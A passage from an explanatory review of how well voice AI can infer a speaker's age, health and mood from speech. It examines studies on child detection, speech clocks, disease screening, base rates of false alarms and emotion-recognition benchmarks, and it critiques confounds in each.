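The evidence on noise is mixed. Stewart and colleagues tested six-second voice-assistant recordings under nine background-noise conditions. Gemini's error rate on the over-13 question was 6.1% with the noise and 3.6% on the ordinary scripted recordings, while Nemotron's was 17.4% with the noise and 23.8% on the ordinary recordings. The test included only 28 children, so neither difference is clear. None of these studies compared near and distant microphones, so an error of about five years is an optimistic figure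 for someone speaking from across the room.

### Telling a child from an adult

Telling a seven-year-old from a 40-year-old should be much easier than estimating either person's age, because their voices differ in both pitch and formants. A woman with a high voice may overlap in pitch with a 12-year-old, but her longer vocal tract produces lower formants, which help to distinguish them. Stewart and colleagues note that purpose-built classifiers can sort children's speech into age groups fairly accurately.

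The general-purpose models in their own experiments were less dependable. The 28 children in the voice-assistant recordings were aged 5 to 10. Gemini judged them to be over 13 in 3.6% of its answers on scripted speech and 9.5% on spontaneous speech. Nemotron did so in 23.8% and 39.5%. Every model that answered also judged some children to be over 18. However, the test included no adults, so a model that always answered "child" would have scored perfectly.

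The sound of the recordings helped the models estimate age. When the researchers gave Gemini and GPT-4o transcripts of the 30-second recordings instead of audio, each model judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13, the age at which the main US law on children's data stops applying.

How a product uses repeated answers matters as much as the error rate. In the noise experiment, Gemini answered the over-13 question up to 27 times for each child. If every answer had an independent 6.1% chance of being wrong, the model would misclassify a child at least once with probability

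1 − (1 − 0.061)²⁷ ≈ 82%

The actual figure was 68%, so the mistakes were somewhat concentrated in particular children. Yet Gemini did not misclassify any child in most of its answers about that child. A product that switched off its protections after a single "adult" result would therefore fail many children whom a majority vote would protect. Majority voting worked less well on the six-second clips of older children, where the three models still misclassified 12% to 38% of the children.

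### Placing someone above or below 18

A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may sound equally adult, because the voice doesn't change suddenly at 18 and most boys' voices have already broken by then.

A mean error of five years is therefore large for this task. Assume that a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The standard deviation is then

5 × √(π/2) ≈ 6.27 years

For someone who is exactly 17, the estimate reaches 18 if the error is at least +1 year (0.16 standard deviations), which has a probability of about 44%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

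| True age | Chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of 18 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 32% |
| 17 | 44% |
| 19 | 44% |
| 21 | 32% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 30 | 3% |

A company could keep more teenagers out of an adult service by requiring a higher estimated age. It would have to require an estimate of at least 27.3 years to let through only 5% of 17-year-olds. It would then treat 64% of 25-year-olds and 33% of 30-year-olds as minors.

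Real errors are unlikely to be centred on the speaker's true age. The five-year figure comes mostly from adults, and Feng and colleagues' youngest band begins at 18, so neither result measures performance on teenagers. Models' estimates also tend towards the middle of the age range, as Stewart and colleagues found even among children aged 5 to 10. A model trained mainly on adults may therefore guess too high for teenagers. If it overestimates a 17-year-old's age by three years on average, the chance of an estimate of 18 or more rises from 44% to 63%.

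### The speech clock and biological ageing

A person's biological age is the chronological age at which their body's condition would be typical. Researchers have no single agreed measure of it and estimate it from evidence such as brain scans or chemical marks on DNA.

In *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* (*Science Advances*, 30 September 2026), Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues proposed speech as a cheaper source of evidence. They studied 2,928 Spanish speakers in five Latin American countries. Slightly more than half were healthy, and nearly all the others had Alzheimer's disease or another form of dementia. In quiet rooms, the participants described a short film, listed animals, vegetables and words beginning with a given letter, and retold a story twice. These demanding tasks gave the model several minutes of speech per person.

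Software extracted more than 700 measurements and condensed them into seven groups. Two groups describe the voice, one covering timing and the other pitch, jitter, shimmer and the harmonic-to-noise ratio. The other five describe the words, including how common, concrete and emotional they are. A model then estimated each person's age from all seven groups.

The mean error was 9.04 years. The participants' ages had a standard deviation of 10.84 years, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, giving everyone the average age would have produced an error of about 8.6. Illness may account for part of the poor result, since the researchers expected dementia to make speech seem older. But the paper also reports an R² of 0.44, meaning that the model explains 44% of the variation in age, and this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra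 weight, was 11.05 years. With the reported spread of ages, that implies

R² = 1 − (11.05/10.84)² ≈ −0.04

The figures may come from different subsets or versions of the predictions. The researchers also applied a correction that raised the correlation between estimated and real age from 0.44 to 0.74. The correction uses each person's real age, so a smart speaker could not apply it to a user whose age it did not know.

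The main text gives no error for the two groups of voice measurements on their own, so the study does not establish how well the voice alone reveals age. The two most important groups in the age model were timing and the kinds of words people used. In a separate comparison, measurements of the words distinguished patients from healthy people better than acoustic measurements did. The audio processing may have made the voice measurements less informative, because it reduced the recordings to roughly telephone quality, which can distort jitter and shimmer.

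The claim about biological ageing rests on the speech age gap, the estimated age minus the chronological age. Larger gaps correlated with older-looking brain scans at 0.42 to 0.53, but with DNA-based measures at only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. Gaps were also larger among people who had lived in harsher social conditions, and education influenced the language measurements more than age did. Older-seeming speech may therefore partly reflect less schooling, although the differences between healthy people and patients remained after the researchers adjusted for education.

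In Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging*, co-author Adolfo García argues that speech avoids the cost and inconvenience of scans and blood tests. The analysis compared different people at one time. Showing that someone is ageing unusually fast would require repeated recordings of the same person. The mean error was nine years, so an estimate of 70 for a 60-year-old may be a typical error.

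## Health

Illness can disturb how a speaker decides what to say, finds the words and grammar, or moves the lungs, vocal folds, tongue and lips. In *SpeechDx*, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) sorted illnesses by which of these stages they mainly affect and compared 12 audio models on recordings of patients and healthy people. They trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings and tested it on new speakers. The table gives the best model's AUC for each condition.

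| Condition | What it mainly disturbs | Best AUC | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders of the larynx | Vocal folds | 0.93 | 142 |
| COVID-19 | Breathing | 0.79 | 418 |
| Parkinson's disease | Muscles of speech | 0.82 | 37 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Words and grammar | 0.75 | 46 |
| Depression | Deciding what to say | 0.65 | 56 |

The scores broadly fall as the effect on the voice becomes less direct. One exception is aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, which mainly disturbs words and grammar, yet the best model reached 0.97. Each figure is the highest of 12, which favours lucky results, and the 95% interval for depression, 0.47 to 0.82, includes the score expected from guessing. The scores also reflect whatever the models took from the words.

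### Larynx and lungs

A growth on a vocal fold changes the fold's mass and stiffness and can keep the folds from closing, so the vibration becomes less regular and more air leaks through. Jenkins, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *From voice biomarkers to telemedicine screening*, looked for such lesions in 205 adults. Of these, 52 had benign lesions, 13 had precancerous ones, four had cancer and 136 had none. Their model combined 131 measurements of the sound with age and sex, and used no transcript.

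The model's AUC was 0.81. But the people with lesions were older (median age 55, against 39 in the other group), and a model given only age reached 0.67, so the rise from 0.67 to 0.81 is a better guide to what the voice contributed. Jitter, shimmer and three other standard measurements did not differ reliably between the groups when tested one at a time, so the model must have relied on a combination.

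Lung disease can shorten phrases, add pauses for breath and roughen the voice through coughing. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) describes a model trained on Dutch speech to ignore who is speaking. On a separate English collection, it distinguished asthma from COPD, a chronic narrowing of the airways, with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a version not trained to ignore the speaker. The English recordings had no labels for flare-ups, so this test could not show whether the model detects a patient getting worse.

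### COVID-19 and the effect of matching

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then tested the idea on 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

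The participants recorded coughs, sharp breaths and one sentence, which the team's 2022 preprint quotes as "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Recordings of the sentence gave the best results. Everyone read the same words, so no one could have inferred infection from a transcript. When the researchers randomly split people into training and test groups, the AUC was 0.85.

However, some of the volunteers came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and the others came from the national testing service, which most people used because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. In this sample, a single yes-or-no answer about symptoms also predicted infection with an AUC of 0.85.

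The researchers next built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people with the same mix of ages, sexes, recruitment routes and symptoms, such as cough and sore throat. The model's AUC fell to 0.62 on this group. Training the model on a similarly matched group raised the AUC only to 0.64.

Even the remaining signal may not come from the virus. In one check, the researchers replaced the measurements of each infected person's recording with those of the most similar uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, but it should have fallen to 0.50 if the classifier had relied only on the infection. The researchers considered this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of further confounds.

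Matching on symptoms also removes some real effects of the illness, because COVID-19 can cause a sore throat and a sore throat can change the voice. The score of 0.62 therefore measures what a recording adds for someone who already knows the symptoms. A smart speaker usually would not know them, so a second test is more relevant. In that test, the researchers imitated the general population by assuming that 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. Audio alone scored 0.73, a model using symptoms and personal details scored 0.76, and the two together scored 0.79. The voice carried information about who was ill, but little of it was specific to COVID-19.

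### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes muscles stiff and slow, so speech becomes quieter and more monotonous, and consonants become less precise. Researchers often ask people to hold a vowel, repeat syllables rapidly or read a set text, so most of the evidence comes from the sound rather than the words. In free speech, trouble finding words can also be evidence of the disease.

In *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection of Parkinson's Disease*, Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025) tested how well clinicians and a model based on Whisper could detect the disease from audio alone. Clinicians had less to go on than in an appointment, where they can also watch the patient move. Across five speaking tasks, the model did as well as the clinicians or better, especially for younger patients, women and mild cases.

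How well a model detects Parkinson's disease from speech also depends on the sentence spoken. In *Multi-Channel Spectro-Temporal Representations for Speech-Based Parkinson's Disease Detection*, models reached an AUC of at least 0.93 on Spanish sentences about being very sad or very worried, but about 0.81 to 0.86 on "Mi casa tiene tres cuartos" ("My house has three rooms"). A request for a timer is closer to the sentence about the house, since it gives the speaker little reason to vary pitch and emphasis.

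The most informative study for home use is *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), in which Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from nine speech models, using Spanish, German and Czech recordings. They then tested the classifiers on recordings progressively less like the training data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people. It fell by only 1.9 points on average for a second recording of the same speakers in the same session, but by 12.5 points for new speakers in different recording conditions.

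Classifiers trained on clean recordings lost 16 to 19 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost only 7 to 8 points on clean ones. A set of traditional acoustic measurements, including jitter and shimmer, lost 32 points on average. Moving a model from a clinic to a kitchen would usually mean going from clean sound to noisy sound. *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, for example, used recordings made in a hospital room with a tablet about 30 centimetres from each person's mouth.

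Kopar and colleagues also applied their Parkinson's classifiers to people with dementia, who received similarly high scores. A positive result could therefore reflect neurological decline in general. This is a problem for any system that names a specific disease, but less so for one that only suggests seeing a doctor.

Small collections make the published scores harder to trust. The 0.82 in the table above comes from MDVR-KCL, a set of smartphone recordings of 37 people. Jouaiti and Ma tested the same collection after removing background noise. With one set of acoustic features, their classifier scored 0.87 on the gaps between speech and 0.73 on the full recordings. The 0.87 may be due to chance, because other combinations of features and noise removal scored 0.46 to 0.60 on the gaps and the test group was only about seven people.

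The main benefit of screening at home would be early detection. Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* that results for early disease are hard to compare because studies use different data, languages, tasks and testing methods. Their benchmark gives researchers a common test in which no speaker appears in both the training and test data.

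### Depression

Depression slows thought and movement, so people may speak more slowly, vary their pitch less and give shorter answers. It does not damage the vocal folds or speech muscles. Their words can also reveal depression. A diagnosis requires symptoms that last at least two weeks, which distinguishes depression from a passing mood.

Much of the research on detecting depression from speech uses DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people. Of these, 56 scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire. Several models have reportedly exceeded 90% accuracy on this collection. But each person has one interview and one label, so if the same person's speech is in both the training and test data, a model can succeed by recognising the speaker.

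Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of this speaker leakage. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments, kept only the participants' speech and chose 38 people for the test. Then they made two training sets of 5,117 segments each and used the same test for both. The first set contained no segments from the test speakers. The second contained 714, taken from parts of their interviews that were not in the test.

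One model, a version of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 trained further to detect depression, was right 97.65% of the time when its training data included the test speakers, and 58.74% of the time when it didn't. Labeling everyone in the collection "not depressed" would be right for 70% of them.

After training on the overlapping speakers, the same model could identify which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time, against 2.6% by chance. Training it to discard the speaker's identity raised its accuracy on new speakers only to 62.36%. Since each person attended a single session, the model may have recognised the microphone or the room as well as the voice. The 39-point drop would vary with a different group of 38 people, but it is too large to ignore.

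The interviewer's questions gave models another shortcut. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, an animated character called Ellie asked questions that a hidden operator chose from 191 prompts. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested text models on each side of the conversation separately. One model reached an F1 score of 0.88 from Ellie's side and 0.85 from the participants' side. Another scored 0.84 from Ellie's side and 0.72 from the participants'.

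When participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, the operator tended to ask whether they still went to therapy or why they had stopped, and the models learned to look for those follow-up questions. The second model scored 0.84 on the second half of the interviews, where such questions usually came, and 0.60 on the first half. Combining the two sides of the conversation raised the best score to 0.90.

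All of this evidence comes from transcripts. An audio model that receives both sides of a conversation could use the same shortcut, even if the participant's voice reveals nothing.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the problem in Italian interviews too, where a model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. But on the DAIC-WOZ interviews reserved for final testing, the same type of model scored 0.53 from the interviewer's words and 0.68 from the participants'. The shortcut therefore does not explain every good result, and how much it helps depends on the model and the interviews.

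### Following symptoms from day to day

A smart speaker can compare a person's voice today with their voice last month. This could help detect depression, because it removes the differences between people that mislead models on the DAIC-WOZ interview dataset.

One test is *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, October 2026), which measured the average pitch, pitch range, loudness and duration of individual words in DAIC-WOZ and in 13,600 video diaries by 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. The responders recorded the diaries over periods of up to 90 days and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on the same days.

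Voice measurements were stable when averaged over many words. When the researchers divided each person's speech in two, the averages from the two halves had correlations of at least 0.84. Yet no measurement had a correlation above 0.15 with the severity of depression or PTSD. When the researchers compared each person's voice and symptoms from one day to the next, the correlations were even weaker, no larger than 0.04.

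This is strong evidence against using these four measurements to track PTSD, although the researchers added the day-to-day analysis after seeing other results. The evidence about depression is weaker because they had only one interview per person. The study also leaves out pauses, voice quality and learned embeddings. In the comparison between people, its PTSD data could not rule out a correlation of 0.2, a typical size in research on individual differences.

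### Cognitive decline

Alzheimer's disease affects memory and the ability to find words. People with the disease may search for a name, use a vaguer word or lose track of a story. The pauses while they search are part of the voice, but much of the rest would appear in a transcript. Tests often involve describing a picture or retelling a story, which brings out these difficulties.

Whisper had the highest AUC in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, at 0.75. It was trained to transcribe speech, so its embeddings also contain information about the words. Models trained on sounds of all kinds scored between 0.36 and 0.66. This pattern would be expected if the words mattered most, but the test included only 46 people, and Whisper's 95% interval was 0.59 to 0.89. The much larger speech-clock study also suggests that the words matter most.

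In *Speech Acoustic Markers Can Detect Mild Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, Smith, Williamson and Quatieri (2025) used acoustic features from reading and picture descriptions. The model had to identify which of 42 people with Parkinson's disease also had mild cognitive impairment. Because all the participants had Parkinson's, the model could not succeed just by detecting that disease, but the group is small.

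The review *Development of Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring from Traditional to Digital Biomarkers* describes a study by Hajjar and colleagues that had better medical evidence about each person. The study collected speech, cognitive tests, brain scans and spinal fluid from 206 people, 114 of whom had cognitive impairment, and found that speech features correlated with the established markers. The speech was continuous, so both words and voice could have contributed to the correlations.

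Recording conditions can affect a classifier's results more than the speaker's voice or words do. Jouaiti and Ma cite an earlier experiment on the Pitt corpus, a well-known collection of Alzheimer's recordings, in which a classifier achieved nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts. High scores on that corpus are therefore weak evidence that either voice or words reveal the disease.

Asking for a timer takes little memory because the phrase is familiar. A smart speaker would therefore get most of its evidence of cognitive decline from longer conversations, and much of that evidence would come from the transcript.

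### The case for voice screening

Developers of voice screening accept much of this criticism and argue for better studies. The editorial *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare* presents AHF-Voice as a model. In this prospective study, patients hospitalized with acute heart failure record their voices daily on a smartphone, and the researchers compare the recordings with weight gain and swelling, which are signs of excess fluid. They suspect that the fluid also affects the vocal folds, so the study tests a specific mechanism. It also follows the same people as their condition changes. The published paper covers the study's design and the patients' initial condition, so it does not yet show how well the voice tracks the illness.

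Results are stronger for laryngeal disease. Jenkins and colleagues cite a model by Paterson and colleagues that distinguishes malignant from benign disease of the vocal folds. On an independent set of 1,295 people, it correctly identified 84% of the malignant cases and 65% of the benign ones, down from 88% and 72% on the original test set. The model also used demographic information, so its accuracy can't all be attributed to voice.

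*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of up to 0.90 for detecting depression in 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them patients. The model used acoustic features from a story read aloud and interview answers. Answers to positive and negative questions worked better than answers to neutral ones, which is another reason to expect less from routine commands. The model's estimates also correlated with brain activity in a subset of the participants. That supports a link with depression if the correlation holds among patients alone. If the researchers pooled patients and healthy people, a model that had only learned to tell patients' recordings from the others could produce the same correlation.

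Jenkins and colleagues also defend a high rate of false alarms. They propose using their test to decide which people with persistent hoarseness should have a laryngoscopy first, an examination of the larynx with a camera. The examination is uncomfortable but carries little risk, while missing a cancer can be very serious. This argument is reasonable for patients who already have a symptom and a doctor, but much weaker for a device that listens to whole households.

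### Why most flags would be wrong

Two figures describe a screening test. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 people have an illness, and a test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%. It flags 56 of the 80 ill people. It also flags a quarter of the 920 healthy people, which is 230 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

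56 ÷ (56 + 230) ≈ 20%

The test by Jenkins and colleagues had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 57%. In their study, a third of the participants had lesions, as did half of those the test flagged. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups in which lesions are rarer.

| People with lesions per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
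| 337 (as in the study) | 293 | 288 | 50% |
| 80 | 70 | 399 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 429 | 2% |

Detection would probably be less accurate in real households. Bhalla and colleagues point out that most datasets contain people who are either completely healthy or have been ill for years. Disease is harder to detect in its early stages, and a healthy person with a cold is easier to mistake for a patient.

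A flag that is usually wrong can still have commercial value. In the first example, 20% of the people flagged are ill, compared with 8% of the whole group. The flag would be useless as a diagnosis, but an advertiser selling a treatment might pay to reach the 286 people flagged, even though 230 of them are healthy.

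## Mood

A mood is shorter than depression and may last only an afternoon, while a flash of anger lasts seconds. Voice research deals mostly with brief emotions because its recordings are often only three or four seconds long. To follow someone's mood, a system would have to combine many such recordings.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Suppose someone comes home annoyed and asks for a timer in an even voice. The annoyance is the felt emotion. The expressed emotion is whatever the person puts into the voice, deliberately or not, which here is very little. The perceived emotion is what a listener hears, which might be calm or tiredness. An actor can do the reverse and express fury without feeling it.

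In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) use the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to separate what a speaker expresses in the sound, what a listener perceives, and whether the listener acts on it. Their experiment does not involve felt emotion, because a speech synthesiser produced the voices.

Most collections of emotional speech also label only expressed or perceived emotion. For CREMA-D, Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2014) told 91 actors which of six emotions to express and then asked a large crowd what they perceived. MELD consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, labeled by majority vote among annotators. MSP-Podcast contains natural speech from podcasts, but its labels also come from annotators, who could not know what the speakers felt. A model trained on these collections learns to predict the emotion that an actor intended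 or that strangers would attribute to a voice.

Predicting what people feel would require their own reports of their emotions. The World Trade Center responders who kept video diaries gave such self-reports, but about symptoms rather than mood. Engadget reported that Alexa+ can detect mood but did not say whether this meant how a person feels or how they sound. If Alexa+ was trained on the usual data, it could at best judge how a person sounds.

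### Arousal and valence

Many researchers describe emotions by two numbers, arousal and valence, instead of by names. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Fury and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while sadness and contentment are both low in arousal.

Arousal is easier to hear than valence because it affects the whole speech apparatus. An agitated person breathes harder and tenses the muscles of the larynx, so the voice becomes louder, higher and often faster. This happens in both fury and delight, so loudness and pitch do little to tell the two apart. Valence affects subtler features, such as voice quality and the way pitch rises and falls. Words often make valence clear at once, as in "I love it" and "I hate it".

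For years, models that analysed sound predicted arousal much better than valence. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) narrowed the gap in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* by training large speech models further on MSP-Podcast. For valence, their best model reached a concordance correlation of 0.638 with the annotators' ratings, the best result so far for a model that received no transcript. Concordance correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low. However, the researchers traced the gain to linguistic content, which the models had learned to extract from the sound during the extra training.

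Luo and colleagues later used one of these models to check 706 pairs of recordings. In each pair, the same synthetic voice said the same words, once neutrally and once with frustration. Estimated arousal was higher for the frustrated version in 76% of pairs, and average arousal rose from 0.512 to 0.548. Average valence rose only from 0.494 to 0.499, a slight shift toward pleasant even though frustration is unpleasant. A model that estimates valence mainly from the words should behave like this. But the frustration was mild, and a more bitter voice might have lowered the valence estimate.

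### Actors reading fixed sentences

CREMA-D's actors all read the same 12 sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock". People identified the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from sound alone, compared with 17% for guessing among six options. They did better with silent video (58.2%) and best with both (63.6%). Some of the errors may have occurred because the actors didn't convey the intended emotion, such as fear.

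Human accuracy varies widely with the task. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, made synthetic speech that imitated CREMA-D's actors and played 150 clips to three listeners. The listeners' majority answer matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. That task had five options instead of six, and a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. Two of the listeners were on the research team.

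Software, too, recognizes emotion much more easily when it is strongly acted. Luo and colleagues gave eight audio language models recordings of neutrally worded sentences from RAVDESS, another collection of acted speech, and asked whether each speaker sounded neutral or frustrated. Seven of the models answered "frustrated" for 73–100% of the very angry clips and for none of the clips spoken in a neutral tone.

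Subtle emotions are harder to recognise than distinct speaking styles such as whispering. In the experiment by Koduru and colleagues on seven speaking styles, the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised whispering 94% of the time and laughing speech 85%, but a happy voice only 44% and a sad one 30%. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. Whispering and laughter change how the vocal folds vibrate, while a sad voice may differ only slightly from a tired or quiet one.

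### Why natural speech is harder

MELD's dialogue is scripted, but it is closer to conversation than isolated sentences are. Combei's best model using sound scored 49.3 out of 100 on seven emotions, measured by a version of F1 that gives common emotions more weight.

Actors in a recording studio exaggerate emotion so that listeners can hear it. People talking to an assistant have no such aim, and Luo and colleagues note that frustration with machines is quieter and less intense than acted anger. Natural emotions are often mixed, so annotators disagree and no model can match every annotator. Annotators may also rely on the story, the words or a speaker's face, none of which a model can recover from the voice.

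Training on acted emotions may help models only a little with conversational speech. Peng and colleagues trained two open models on questions about sound, using recordings that included acted emotions. On one emotion test, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 57% to about 77%. On seven tests of emotion and sarcasm in conversation, it gained only 4.3 points on average, and the other model, Gemma-4 12B, lost 4.1. The conversational tests also used question formats absent from the training, which may partly explain the weaker results.

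The voice-AI company Hume AI found a similar difference between scripted and more natural material. Its *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 voice agents either a user's recording or its transcript, and people rated how well each agent responded to an ambiguous tone. Ten agents did better with the recording on the ten scripted scenarios, but only four did on the nine naturalistic ones, and ten did worse. Much of this may be chance, because the sets were small and nine agents did better with the recording on one set and worse on the other.

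Noise also makes mood harder to infer, and removing it can make inference worse. When Combei cleaned MELD's recordings with a noise-removal network, the strongest speech model's best score on the development data fell from 48.9 to 46.6, though another model's rose by 0.8. He suggests that the cleaning also removed faint non-verbal sounds that carry emotion. The noise-filtering chip in a new Echo Dot could likewise remove sighs and breaths.

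### How much of the emotion is in the words

On MELD, Combei's model using automatic transcripts scored 51.5, and the model using sound scored 49.3. The sound model's score does not measure the voice alone, because speech embeddings also contain information about the words.

By contrast, Yadavalli and colleagues estimated that audio reveals much more about emotion than text does. They used different recordings and text models, and scriptwriters may put more emotion into dialogue than people do in ordinary speech. How much the voice reveals about emotion compared with the words therefore depends heavily on the material.

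Testing a model on speech whose tone conflicts with its words shows which of the two it follows. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) describes such a test, in which accuracy fell for models of several types, including one built specifically to recognize emotion. In one example, a hitman whose target was an old friend reports in a sad voice, but in neutral words, that the mission is complete.

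### The LISTEN benchmark

The fullest comparison of words and voice in audio language models is LISTEN, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, published in October 2025. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion, and the clips last 3.5 seconds on average. The questions fall into four conditions:

- Neutral words (3,428 questions): actors say plain sentences with various emotions.
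- Matching words (3,155): the words and the voice express the same emotion. The clips come from acted dialogue, television, online videos and podcasts.
- Conflicting words (381): the speaker is sarcastic, so the words suggest one emotion and the voice another.
- No words (975): the clip contains only sounds such as laughter, sighs or breathing.

In the first three conditions, the researchers gave the models the transcript, the recording or both. They tested six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Qwen3-Instruct, and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Qwen3-Instruct received only text.

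A model that favours one answer can beat random guessing without using the recording. The researchers therefore calculated a separate chance level for each model:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips whose correct label is i. If a model answers "neutral" 60% of the time and "sad" 40% of the time, while 20% of the clips are neutral and 30% are sad, it should score 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 24% by chance.

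The table gives the accuracy from recordings alone, in percent, with this chance level in parentheses.

| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
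| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
| Always the most common emotion | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

The neutral sentences are the closest to smart-speaker commands. With only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, because "neutral" was always the right answer. With only the recording, where the right answer was the emotion in the voice, it scored 34.9% and still answered "neutral" too often. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni the transcript as well as the recording cut its accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. The recording already contained the words, so the written version must have made the model rely less on the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved to 41.7% with both.

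When words and voice matched, sound added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% with the recording added. The models tended to label sarcastic clips "ridicule" or "frustration" whatever the specific emotion was, which suggests that they detected the conflict between words and voice but could not interpret it. From sound alone, no model did better in this condition than always naming the most common emotion. On wordless sounds, every model did far worse than that.

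Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". The drop in Qwen2.5-Omni's score is strong evidence for this, but the conclusion is too sweeping for the neutral sentences, on which the two best models scored about twice what they would have by always giving the most common answer. The comparison also doesn't include human listeners. Some of the neutral sentences came from CREMA-D, and people identified only 40.9% of its emotions from sound. Some of the models' apparent failure to use the voice may therefore be due to the difficulty of the task.

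### What newer tests add

Chen, Ho and colleagues generated synthetic speech of positive, neutral and negative sentences in angry, sad, happy, disgusted and neutral voices. They tested whether models could identify both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. For angry voices, Audio Flamingo 3 got both right in 88% of clips with negative words, 44% with positive words and 2% with neutral words.

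Training on such synthetic clips raised three open models' accuracy at recognising emotion in the voice from 36–43% to 75–78%. On recordings from LISTEN, however, two gained only 1.3 and 5.5 points, and the third lost 3.5. The models had mostly learned to recognise emotion in that kind of synthetic speech.

Luo and colleagues ran the new test most relevant to smart speakers, since people often become irritated with assistants. They used 55 synthetic voices to produce 353 ordinary requests, such as science questions and maths problems. Each request had four versions, which paired neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated.

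When the wording was neutral, no model answered "frustrated" for more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts from 50 of the requests. They called 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones frustrated, so they were right about 65% of the time. The models were right 48–50% of the time on the same excerpts, the same as guessing. But when a neutral voice spoke frustrated words, the models answered "frustrated" in 40–75% of clips, even though they were told to ignore the words.

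Current models can detect stronger emotion. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou asked four live voice systems whether callers sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably recognised all three. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did so in all 20 trials of each, with no false alarms on the matching calm or sincere clips. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, labelled the calm caller frightened every time. All five human listeners also recognised the emotion in every clip, so these voices were far more obvious than the frustrated ones.

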